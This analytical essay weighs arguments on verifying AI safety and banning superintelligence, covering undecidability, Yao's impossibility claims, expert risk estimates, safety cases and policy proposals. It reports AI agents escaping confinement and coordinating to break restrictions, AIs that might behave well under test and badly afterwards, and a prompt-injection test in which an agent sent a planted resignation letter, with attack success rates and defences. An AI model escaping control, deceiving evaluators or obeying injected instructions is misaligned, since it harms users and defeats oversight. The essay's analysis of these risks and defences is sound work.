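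Alfonseca and colleagues provide a good example themselves. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 nobody knew whether the best known five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 others might eventually stop. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals proved that it was, and checked the proof by computer. The result gives some support to both sides, because people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but the difficulty can rise very steeply, as it does with six-state machines.

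The theorem also allows a checker that in effect imposes a conditional ban, approving a program only if it can prove the program harmless and blocking everything else. Such a checker never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones. The theorem rules out a checker that never makes either mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice people would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive"; however, all the errors could be false alarms.

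Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a cautious checker would ever approve anything as useful as a superintelligence. Current methods of proof work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to deal with the whole world. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to do for reasons, so CSER doesn't consider them unpredictable in principle. It accepts that they are hard to predict in practice, but argues that designers can make software more predictable.

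CSER is right about the theorem, but there are still strong practical reasons to doubt that today's AI can be verified as safe. Developers train large neural networks instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody knows how to define "harms people" precisely enough for a proof. These reasons don't depend on Turing's result, and they could weaken as methods improve.

### From "undecidable" to "probably harmful"

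Suppose one program in a billion is harmful in one collection, and half the programs are harmful in another. The halting problem is undecidable for both. Its undecidability therefore gives no information about the chance that a program from either collection will hurt someone, so it can't show whether that chance is above the break-even probability.

Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody has formally proved that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. People use their phones anyway, because they have good practical reasons to think it won't. If undecidability were enough to justify a ban, it would justify banning phones. Alfonseca and colleagues say only that it is "not obvious" whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

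Evidence about what AI systems do is more useful here. In the September 2026 interview, Yampolskiy said that a recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a confined environment, confirmed a prediction he had published in 2012. One escape raises the probability that similar containers will fail, which the theorem can't do, but it can't show that every future container will fail.

The halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real computer, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with limited memory and a fixed input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will loop forever. A checker could in principle wait to see which happens. But 300 bits of memory can be in about 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so checking could take too long to be practical.

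### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes AI alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, as resting on "a fundamental logical contradiction", and offers five "pillars of impossibility". The strongest one concerns how hard it is to verify that an AI is safe.

An AI that receives *m* yes-or-no facts about its situation before acting can face 2^*m* possible situations. One situation in which it does something terrible is enough to show that it is unsafe, but showing that it is perfectly safe requires ruling out terrible behavior in all of them. With 100 facts, there are about 10^30 situations.

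Yao proves that no fast method can check whether any given AI is perfectly safe, unless a fast method also exists for checking whether any given logical formula is true in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can check formulas this way. Yao's proof turns any formula into an AI that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. This AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in every case, so a fast safety checker could also check formulas quickly. Technically, the verification problem is "coNP-complete".

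This result is about the worst case. Engineers can regularly check logical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables because the formulas that come up in practice have a structure that makes them easier to check. Someone who wants an AI to be checkable can try to design it with such a structure.

Yao also assumes much of what an advocate of a ban would need to prove. Yao counts an agent as safe only if somebody has proved that it won't cause catastrophic harm on any possible input. This zero-risk standard is an assumption of the paper, not a finding. A second assumption is that the error society tolerates will approach zero as AI gets more powerful. It is reasonable to demand a smaller risk when the possible harm is larger, as Germany's constitutional court did for reactors, but at any given level of harm the permitted error is still above zero.

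Yao says that the result also holds when people tolerate some error, but the proof covers only error rates below one in 2^*m*. A single bad situation already produces an error rate that high, so the proof covers only tolerances that allow no errors.

| Yes-or-no facts | Possible situations | The proof applies if the permitted error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 29 | 537 million | 1 in 537 million |
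| 100 | about 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 |

The paper's proof covers an error limit of one in a billion only for simple systems, those that take in 29 facts or fewer. Such a system has at most 537 million possible situations, which an ordinary computer could check one by one. The paper expects society to demand this limit of powerful AI, and claims that the proof covers it for any sufficiently complex system. But for an AI that takes in 100 facts, one in a billion is far more lenient than any limit the proof covers.

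Testing could in principle verify a limit like that. By the 3/*n* rule, 3 billion random trials without a failure would show that the error rate is probably below one in a billion, however many situations are possible. Yao's best reply is that random trials mislead when something is searching for the exceptions. A capable AI with the wrong goals might look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, or behave well during tests and badly afterwards. The same problem arises in the dispute over encryption, where past break-ins are a poor guide to what a new attacker will find. But the strength of this reply depends on how likely an AI is to have such goals, which the proof doesn't establish.

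Yao also calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error in a billion decisions, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. The calculation shows how quickly tiny risks add up, but it counts every error as a catastrophe. If only one error in a million were catastrophic, a catastrophe would happen about every 32,000 years on average.

### Rare designs

Another of Yao's pillars is that safe AI systems are so rare among all possible ones that nobody could find one. In mathematical terms, they have "measure zero", like a single point on a line, so a random choice would practically never hit one. Yampolskiy similarly argues that the first AI with human-level general abilities will be "essentially randomly drawn" from the designs that are easiest to build, making the chance of a safe one "infinitely small".

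Yao's proof has a gap. Yao measures how far each system is from behaving unsafely, and argues that a tiny change can always bring a safe system below the required margin. This is true of a system exactly at the margin, but a system with room to spare stays safe after a small enough change, just as someone two metres from a cliff can safely move a centimetre. If even one such system exists, all systems close enough to it are also safe, and the safe systems don't have measure zero.

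To support the claim, the paper reports an experiment with 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, of which 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard below 1 per cent. The experiment used a looser definition of safety than the proof, so it doesn't refute the theorem. But it hardly supports the claim that nobody could find a safe system, since random selection found 186.

Developers also don't choose designs at random. Almost no random arrangement of steel and glass is a working lift, yet engineers build lifts every day. The rarity of good designs matters if developers can't tell them from bad ones, or if competition pushes developers towards whatever is quickest to build. Both are real worries about AI, but they need supporting evidence about developers.

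After the five pillars, Yao presents three options. Developers can limit what AI can do so that people can still verify it. They can accept some risk and rely on tests and monitoring instead of proof. Or they can look for new kinds of AI that are safe by construction. The second option remains open because a proof that verification is hard can't show that the remaining risk is too high. To choose among the three, a government would still need to estimate the risk and compare it with what people would gain or lose.

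### Prompt injection

AI agents that read email and browse the web are vulnerable to prompt injection, a flaw that may never go away completely. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. OpenAI described a test in which a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter.

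Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, and programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands separate from data. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this remedy may never work for language models, because they process instructions and data as one stream of text. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both were judging what engineers can achieve with the current kind of model, and neither claimed to have a mathematical proof.

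People drew different conclusions from this. In December 2025, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers (web browsers with a built-in agent) for now, partly because of prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. OpenAI kept its browser on the market. Its agent asked for confirmation before important steps such as sending an email, and people could use it without logging in to their accounts. Anthropic had started its own browser agent in August with 1,000 users and blocked it from certain kinds of site, including financial services.

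The National Cyber Security Centre took a position between these, under which the decision to use an agent depends on the job. It advised developers to limit the damage a misled model can do, and added that if the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

Tests from 2025 show why the advice is sensible. In August, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without special safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. By November, with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards, about 1 per cent succeeded. Anthropic said this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

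The rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. Anthropic published results for Opus 4.5 on a separate, harder set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows what the rate would have been if each attempt had independently had the same 4.7 per cent chance of success.

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
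| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Repeated attempts help attackers a lot, though less than the simple formula predicts, probably because the model resists some kinds of attack much better than others. Developers have released newer models since, so the exact rates are out of date.

Low rates of successful attacks may also not last once attackers adapt. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

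Knowing how often attacks succeed isn't enough to decide whether to block an agent. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 web pages a month, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1 per cent of attacks succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then about one in 1,000 a month. If a successful attack can cost the user at most $500, the expected loss is 50 cents a month, and many people would accept that for the time the agent saves. If it can empty a company account holding $5 million, the expected loss is $5,000 a month, and the company should probably block the agent or take away its access to the account.

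Designers can also build agents that are easier to check. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a system in which a model plans the task from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Ordinary software then controls where each piece of data may go. On a standard set of tasks, an agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. The guarantee is limited, since a malicious web page can still distort the agent's summary of it. But CaMeL blocks whole classes of attack without solving prompt injection in general, and it makes the agent only slightly less useful.

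Yampolskiy could fairly object that these remedies work because the losses are limited. A company can restrict what an agent can access, and it can recover from a stolen password. Nobody yet knows how to similarly limit the damage a superintelligence could do.

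## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some researchers and politicians want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Their proposals differ in what would end the ban, and some have much better premises than others.

### Who wants what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has studied the problem for about two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* argues as follows:

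1. AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability.
2. An AI that can finish long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently, much as a chess program keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does.
3. Developers can't reliably choose those goals, because they train AI on data instead of designing it part by part.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be lethally dangerous.

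MIRI concludes that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare making superintelligence safe to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after lift-off, and to running a reactor that can go out of control faster than its operators can react. They want a treaty under which governments would monitor all large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, destroy data centres that break the rules. As a first step, MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* recommends an "off-switch", which consists of the hardware tracking, monitored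 sites and chain of command that governments would need to enforce a halt. The off-switch has wider appeal than a ban. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), for example, strongly supports it but somewhat disagrees with a long halt.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, and people as far apart politically as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon.

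Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In a September 2026 essay for Time, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti's June 2026 essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, gives the main reason for a ban: there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI vastly smarter than people.

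On the day the Time essay appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also ban any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that there is also a British bill.

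The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, but the summary includes no condition for ending the ban on superintelligence. The ban in the October statement, however, could end if the evidence changed.

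The bill may also ban much more than its title suggests. It covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can do this. If so, people would lose products they already use, and the bill's supporters would have to count that loss against the ban. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI.

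### "Never perfectly safe" and "likely to kill us"

Some campaigners rely on the claim that AI can never be perfectly safe. In Scientific American, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argued that any solution will be "only probabilistic, not airtight", and that a superintelligence would exploit the tiniest hole. Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, told Hunt that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough". UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* defends the October statement partly by arguing that nobody can guarantee control. Sanders has called for a ban on systems that "humanity cannot fully control", a description that also fits today's chatbots.

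Hunt makes a better argument almost in passing, which is that AI is very unlikely to be controllable even with more research. Yampolskiy suggested to him that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 to 2 per cent. Hunt put the increase at one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Either estimate would justify a ban without a rule against imperfect safety, because a 98 per cent chance of extinction is enough under almost any rule.

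MIRI's case is of this second kind. MIRI accepts that there are probably ways in principle to build a safe superintelligence, but doubts that anyone will find them soon with current methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI paper, objects to an "unacceptably high likelihood" of extinction rather than to any likelihood above zero. New research showing that the risk was one in a billion would defeat MIRI's argument but not the argument from perfect safety. MIRI's argument is much better because evidence can count against it.

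Two employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill gave different reasons. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cerón Uribe's reason doesn't require disaster to be likely, but it still depends on roughly how likely disaster is. It resembles Buchak's rule that people who choose for others should be cautious.

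### What the experts estimate

Estimates of that likelihood run from well under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, same tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% or 10% (medians) |
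| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI | about 50% |
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction without a strong policy response | over 90% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but the two groups' views barely converged.

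In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 per cent when the question was about future AI advances in general and 10 per cent when it mentioned people's inability to control them. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many of them had no settled figure in mind.

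The other estimates come from individuals. Irving, who wrote *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Hinton's 10 per cent was the figure he would give governments, but MIRI also quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 per cent. He has explained elsewhere that he gives lower figures to allow for the views of colleagues who are less worried.

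These numbers also measure different risks. A 3 per cent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by then. If there were a 50 per cent chance that nobody does, and no other AI could cause extinction, the risk from building one would be 6 per cent. MIRI's figure applies only if governments don't stop superintelligence from being built.

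Despite their record, the superforecasters did not foresee how fast AI would improve, and neither did the experts. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI did win gold by then. These poor forecasts of progress don't show that the extinction estimates were too low, since an AI can be capable without being deadly. The organisers found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on the long-term danger.

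### Which past cases count

Estimates of the danger differ so much partly because nobody has agreed on how often fears of new technologies prove justified. In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun listed old fears that now look silly, such as the Catholic Church's fear of the printing press and the belief that passengers on a fast train couldn't breathe. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*. They reason that if people have usually exaggerated the danger of new technologies, they are probably exaggerating the danger of AI.

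A common reply is that this record has survivorship bias, because it counts only the technologies that people kept. Suppose 100 technologies provoked serious warnings, and 30 of the warnings were right. People abandoned those 30 technologies, as they abandoned passenger airships filled with hydrogen. Anyone who looks only at the remaining 70 will conclude that the warnings were always wrong, though 30 per cent of them were right. Warnings can also look false because people heeded them and made the technology safer.

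Survivorship bias makes the historical record useless for estimating how often technologies cause human extinction. Observers would find no past extinctions whether such technologies were rare or common, because nobody would be alive to observe one. The record is better evidence about smaller disasters, because people survive to document them.

This reply only removes one reason for thinking that AI is safe; it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. A fair count might still find that most alarms were false. Such a count would also need a reference class. LeCun uses inventions in general. MIRI points to Go, where AI went in a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. Others compare superintelligence to the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for less capable ones. Each comparison captures a real feature of superintelligence, but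 they give very different rates.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. They are right that these estimates shouldn't be trusted as much as accident statistics. But a government that ignores them still has to decide whether to allow superintelligence, and allowing it implies that the risk is low enough. It is more useful to ask how low the risk would have to be.

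### A break-even example

Suppose that a superintelligence that works as intended would do as much good for people alive today as saving a billion lives, and that one that fails would kill all 8 billion of them. Failure would also mean losing the good that success would have done, so the difference between the two outcomes is 9 billion lives. If the alternative is a permanent ban that leaves the world as it is, the break-even probability of failure is one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should allow superintelligence, and someone who agrees with Irving should ban it.

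The figure of one billion lives is a guess. If success were worth 4 billion lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The alternative matters at least as much as this figure.

Delaying superintelligence gives up far less of its benefit than banning it permanently. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, has proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Suppose people alive today would get 80 per cent of the benefit, because some would die before then. The loss would be equivalent to 200 million lives. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 2 percentage points, for instance from 5 to under 3 per cent.

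A ban may also leave other dangers in place. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2023 put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of a world without AI being "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at over 50 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly, because the second includes bad government, from which a country can recover. AI Impacts also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered diseases have about a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If superintelligence would remove that danger and nothing else could, the threshold for a permanent ban rises from 11 to 14 per cent.

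If one country bans superintelligence, a rival may still build it. Suppose the rival certainly would, with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that the benefits would be the same whoever built it. A national ban is then better than no ban only if the country's own developers would have been more dangerous than the rival. If the rival is exactly as careful as they are, the ban makes no difference by itself, but any chance that it leads to a treaty is worth taking if the risk is above 11 per cent. So a rival's existence is a strong objection to a national ban only if the rival is more careless than the country's own developers.

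The last column of the table includes ten future people for every person alive today, under the assumption that each would gain as much from a superintelligence as a person alive today.

| Alternative to building it now | Better for people alive today if | Better with future people counted if |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent ban, and nothing else goes wrong | the risk is above 11% | the risk is above 11% |
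| A permanent ban, with a one-in-30 chance of extinction from disease | the risk is above 14% | the risk is above 14% |
| A national ban, while a rival builds it at 20% risk | the risk is above 20% | the risk is above 20% |
| A delay until 2040 | it cuts the risk by over 2 points | it cuts the risk by over 0.2 points |

Counting future generations lowers the level of risk that would justify a permanent ban to about 1 per cent if they would gain nothing from superintelligence. If they would gain as much as anyone else, a permanent ban deprives them too, and the threshold doesn't change. A delay, however, takes nothing from people who would be born after 2040 and improves their chance of being born. On these figures, even a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38 per cent should favour a delay that would cut it to below about 0.18 per cent.

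### Jet engines and resilience

LeCun thinks safety comes from building things and improving them. In 2024 he compared people who saw an urgent need to control superhuman AI to someone in 1925 demanding rules for airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such planes safe before the jet engine was invented, and that engineers did so over the decades that followed.

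Part of that argument has become less convincing, and it is no longer too early to discuss the rules. LeCun added that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. But according to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

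The other part, about learning by doing, is a serious objection to a ban. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, broke up in the air several times in 1953 and 1954. Investigators traced the later crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers built stronger planes. A ban on jets in 1950 would have prevented those deaths, but it would also have kept engineers from learning how to make jets safer. MIRI replies that many of the problems with superintelligence don't show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them "on the first critical try". The Comet's engineers could examine the wreckage and try again because the crashes killed only the people on board.

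The dispute is about whether small failures will give enough warning. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also expect companies to give an AI important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure, for example by reporting incidents and strengthening defences against hackers and diseases. They worry that enforcing a ban could concentrate AI in a few hands, where a fault or an abuse would affect everybody.

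Resilience is a good policy for dangers that society could recover from. Unlike a ban, it would be valuable even if MIRI turned out to be wrong. But it can't help after extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on their forecast that AI won't suddenly become powerful enough to cause it.

Both sides can find support in the incidents of summer 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Sanders's office, describes how over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in July and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That delay weakens the case for having companies extend trust to AI gradually and watch the results. But people did find the problem, and it was small enough to learn from, as LeCun would expect.

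### Could anyone enforce a ban?

If not everyone followed a ban, those who ignored it could end up with the technology. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its power. That argument should help if leaders agree that nobody could control a superintelligence, but a leader who expects to control it still has a strong reason to continue developing it.

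Miotti thinks inspectors could enforce a treaty because so few companies make the hardware for advanced AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. Data centres for advanced AI use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. This would make a ban easier to enforce than one on encryption, which anyone can download. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

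In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI notes that AI also differs from nuclear weapons, which governments own, because private companies build it and because the same improvements that make it useful also make it dangerous.

If powerful AI could one day run on a home computer, enforcing a ban might require monitoring everyone. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. AI Impacts replies that ordinary regulation has stopped technologies for decades without a police state. Americans almost stopped building nuclear plants after the 1970s, and nobody has seriously pursued cloned soldiers or large-scale geoengineering. Research clusters are also hard to move, and countries that flout international rules rarely attract the best scientists.

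These examples come from a list of technologies that people did resist, so they have a survivorship bias too. The list also includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing after signing a treaty against them. As AI Impacts acknowledges, the evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, which is little help in judging whether a permanent one is feasible. It does make a delay until 2040 look feasible.

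Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objected to the October statement, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He argued that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building one, so governments would need an approved place to build it. He thinks that giving this power to governments, which already have armies and police, would be "the worst possible way" to do it.

Supporters of a ban can answer that scientists could learn a lot from theory and from weaker systems. MIRI can't easily give that answer, because it argues that the worst problems don't appear in weaker systems. The more certain MIRI is of this, the harder it is to see what evidence could produce a scientific consensus. The same difficulty applies to mirror bacteria, but permanently banning superintelligence might mean giving up far greater benefits.

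The benefits lost to a ban on superintelligence depend on what less powerful AI can do. UNSW BusinessThink observes that AI that is not superintelligent already helps to diagnose disease and speed up science. If AI below the limit can deliver most of the medical progress, the ban gives up only the rest. This argument applies to the October statement, but not to a law that also bans today's models.

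### Safety cases and risk thresholds

People who prefer risk reduction want developers to show that each system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulators formally adopted the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies.

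A simple safety case for an AI might use tests to argue that the model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. This argument fails once the model gains that ability. The developer then has to argue that safeguards would contain the model or that it wouldn't misuse the ability, and both are much harder to show.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In most of the work they reviewed, a model counts as safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers make a plane safe through decisions at every stage of its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to look for hazards before training begins and to keep revising the safety case until they retire the system. Otherwise the safety case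 can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the company had already decided.

This criticism matters more for superintelligence than for today's models. If an AI could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, passing the test would be weak evidence that the AI was safe. But nobody yet knows how to predict a neural network's behaviour the way an aircraft designer predicts how a wing will perform under load, so better safety cases require research as well as better practices.

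A safety case also needs a standard to meet, and the usual limits on risk are strict when applied to extinction. Britain's upper limit for members of the public is a one-in-10,000 risk of death a year. If AI has a 3 per cent chance of killing everyone between 2022 and 2100, the average risk to each person is about one in 2,600 a year, nearly four times that limit. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about one in 20,000 a year, which is below the upper limit but about 50 times the lower limit of one in a million. Both limits are meant for ordinary accidents, which leave the rest of the population alive.

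So a person doesn't need to share MIRI's pessimism to conclude that AI developers should have to do far more than they do now. The tournament's experts weren't especially alarmed, yet a chemical plant with the risk they estimated would probably have to close. It would be difficult to hold AI developers to the same standard, because they could choose whichever forecast gave a convenient answer, while a chemical plant's owner can estimate the risk from the failure rates of valves and pumps.

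For this reason companies mostly use capability thresholds, stating what they will do once a model can perform some dangerous task. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to stop or pause if their technology advances faster than their safeguards. In September 2026 it complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

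Anthropic took such a step on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

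In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, which doesn't bind its competitors.

The estimate shows how little one company can slow the whole field, which is the best argument for a law that covers every company. But it measures only part of what the delay achieves. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work before training might prevent a theft or a fault even if rivals don't slow down. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit. The delay also shows that a leading company can pause without an accident forcing it to, though six weeks is much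 shorter than a pause until 2040.

### Could partial safety make things worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) criticize risk reduction using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so a kind onlooker should refuse and let her fall from a height where she will only break a few bones.

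Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. A safety failure, which they define as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that developers shouldn't add safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for anyone who finds it repugnant, not simply as a recommendation. They mention a ban on some kinds of research as one possible response.

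Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One, from optimists, is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, and that each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the last. Even if safeguards usually keep pace with the danger, they may briefly fall behind, and that could be long enough for a catastrophe.

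A second reply is that we could limit the damage when AI fails, like putting a net under the climber. They answer that this can also encourage people to climb higher, or make the timing of a failure less predictable. Unpredictability might increase the average damage. Suppose, for example, that the damage from a failure is the square of the year in which it happens. A failure in year 10 then does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the average damage is 125 units.

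Others say that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters, because people may learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This is their weakest answer. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but developers who have an accident keep their models and knowledge and can carry on from where they were. An early accident may therefore not prevent a later, larger one.

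Suppose that without safety measures AI soon kills 10,000 people. This has a 30 per cent chance of shocking governments into an effective ban. Otherwise, developers continue until a disaster kills a million. The expected toll is 710,000. With safety measures, the early accident doesn't happen, and the measures have a 40 per cent chance of preventing the large disaster too. The expected toll falls to 600,000, so the measures are worth having. If they had only a 20 per cent chance of preventing the large disaster, the expected toll would be 800,000, and Cappelen and colleagues would be right.

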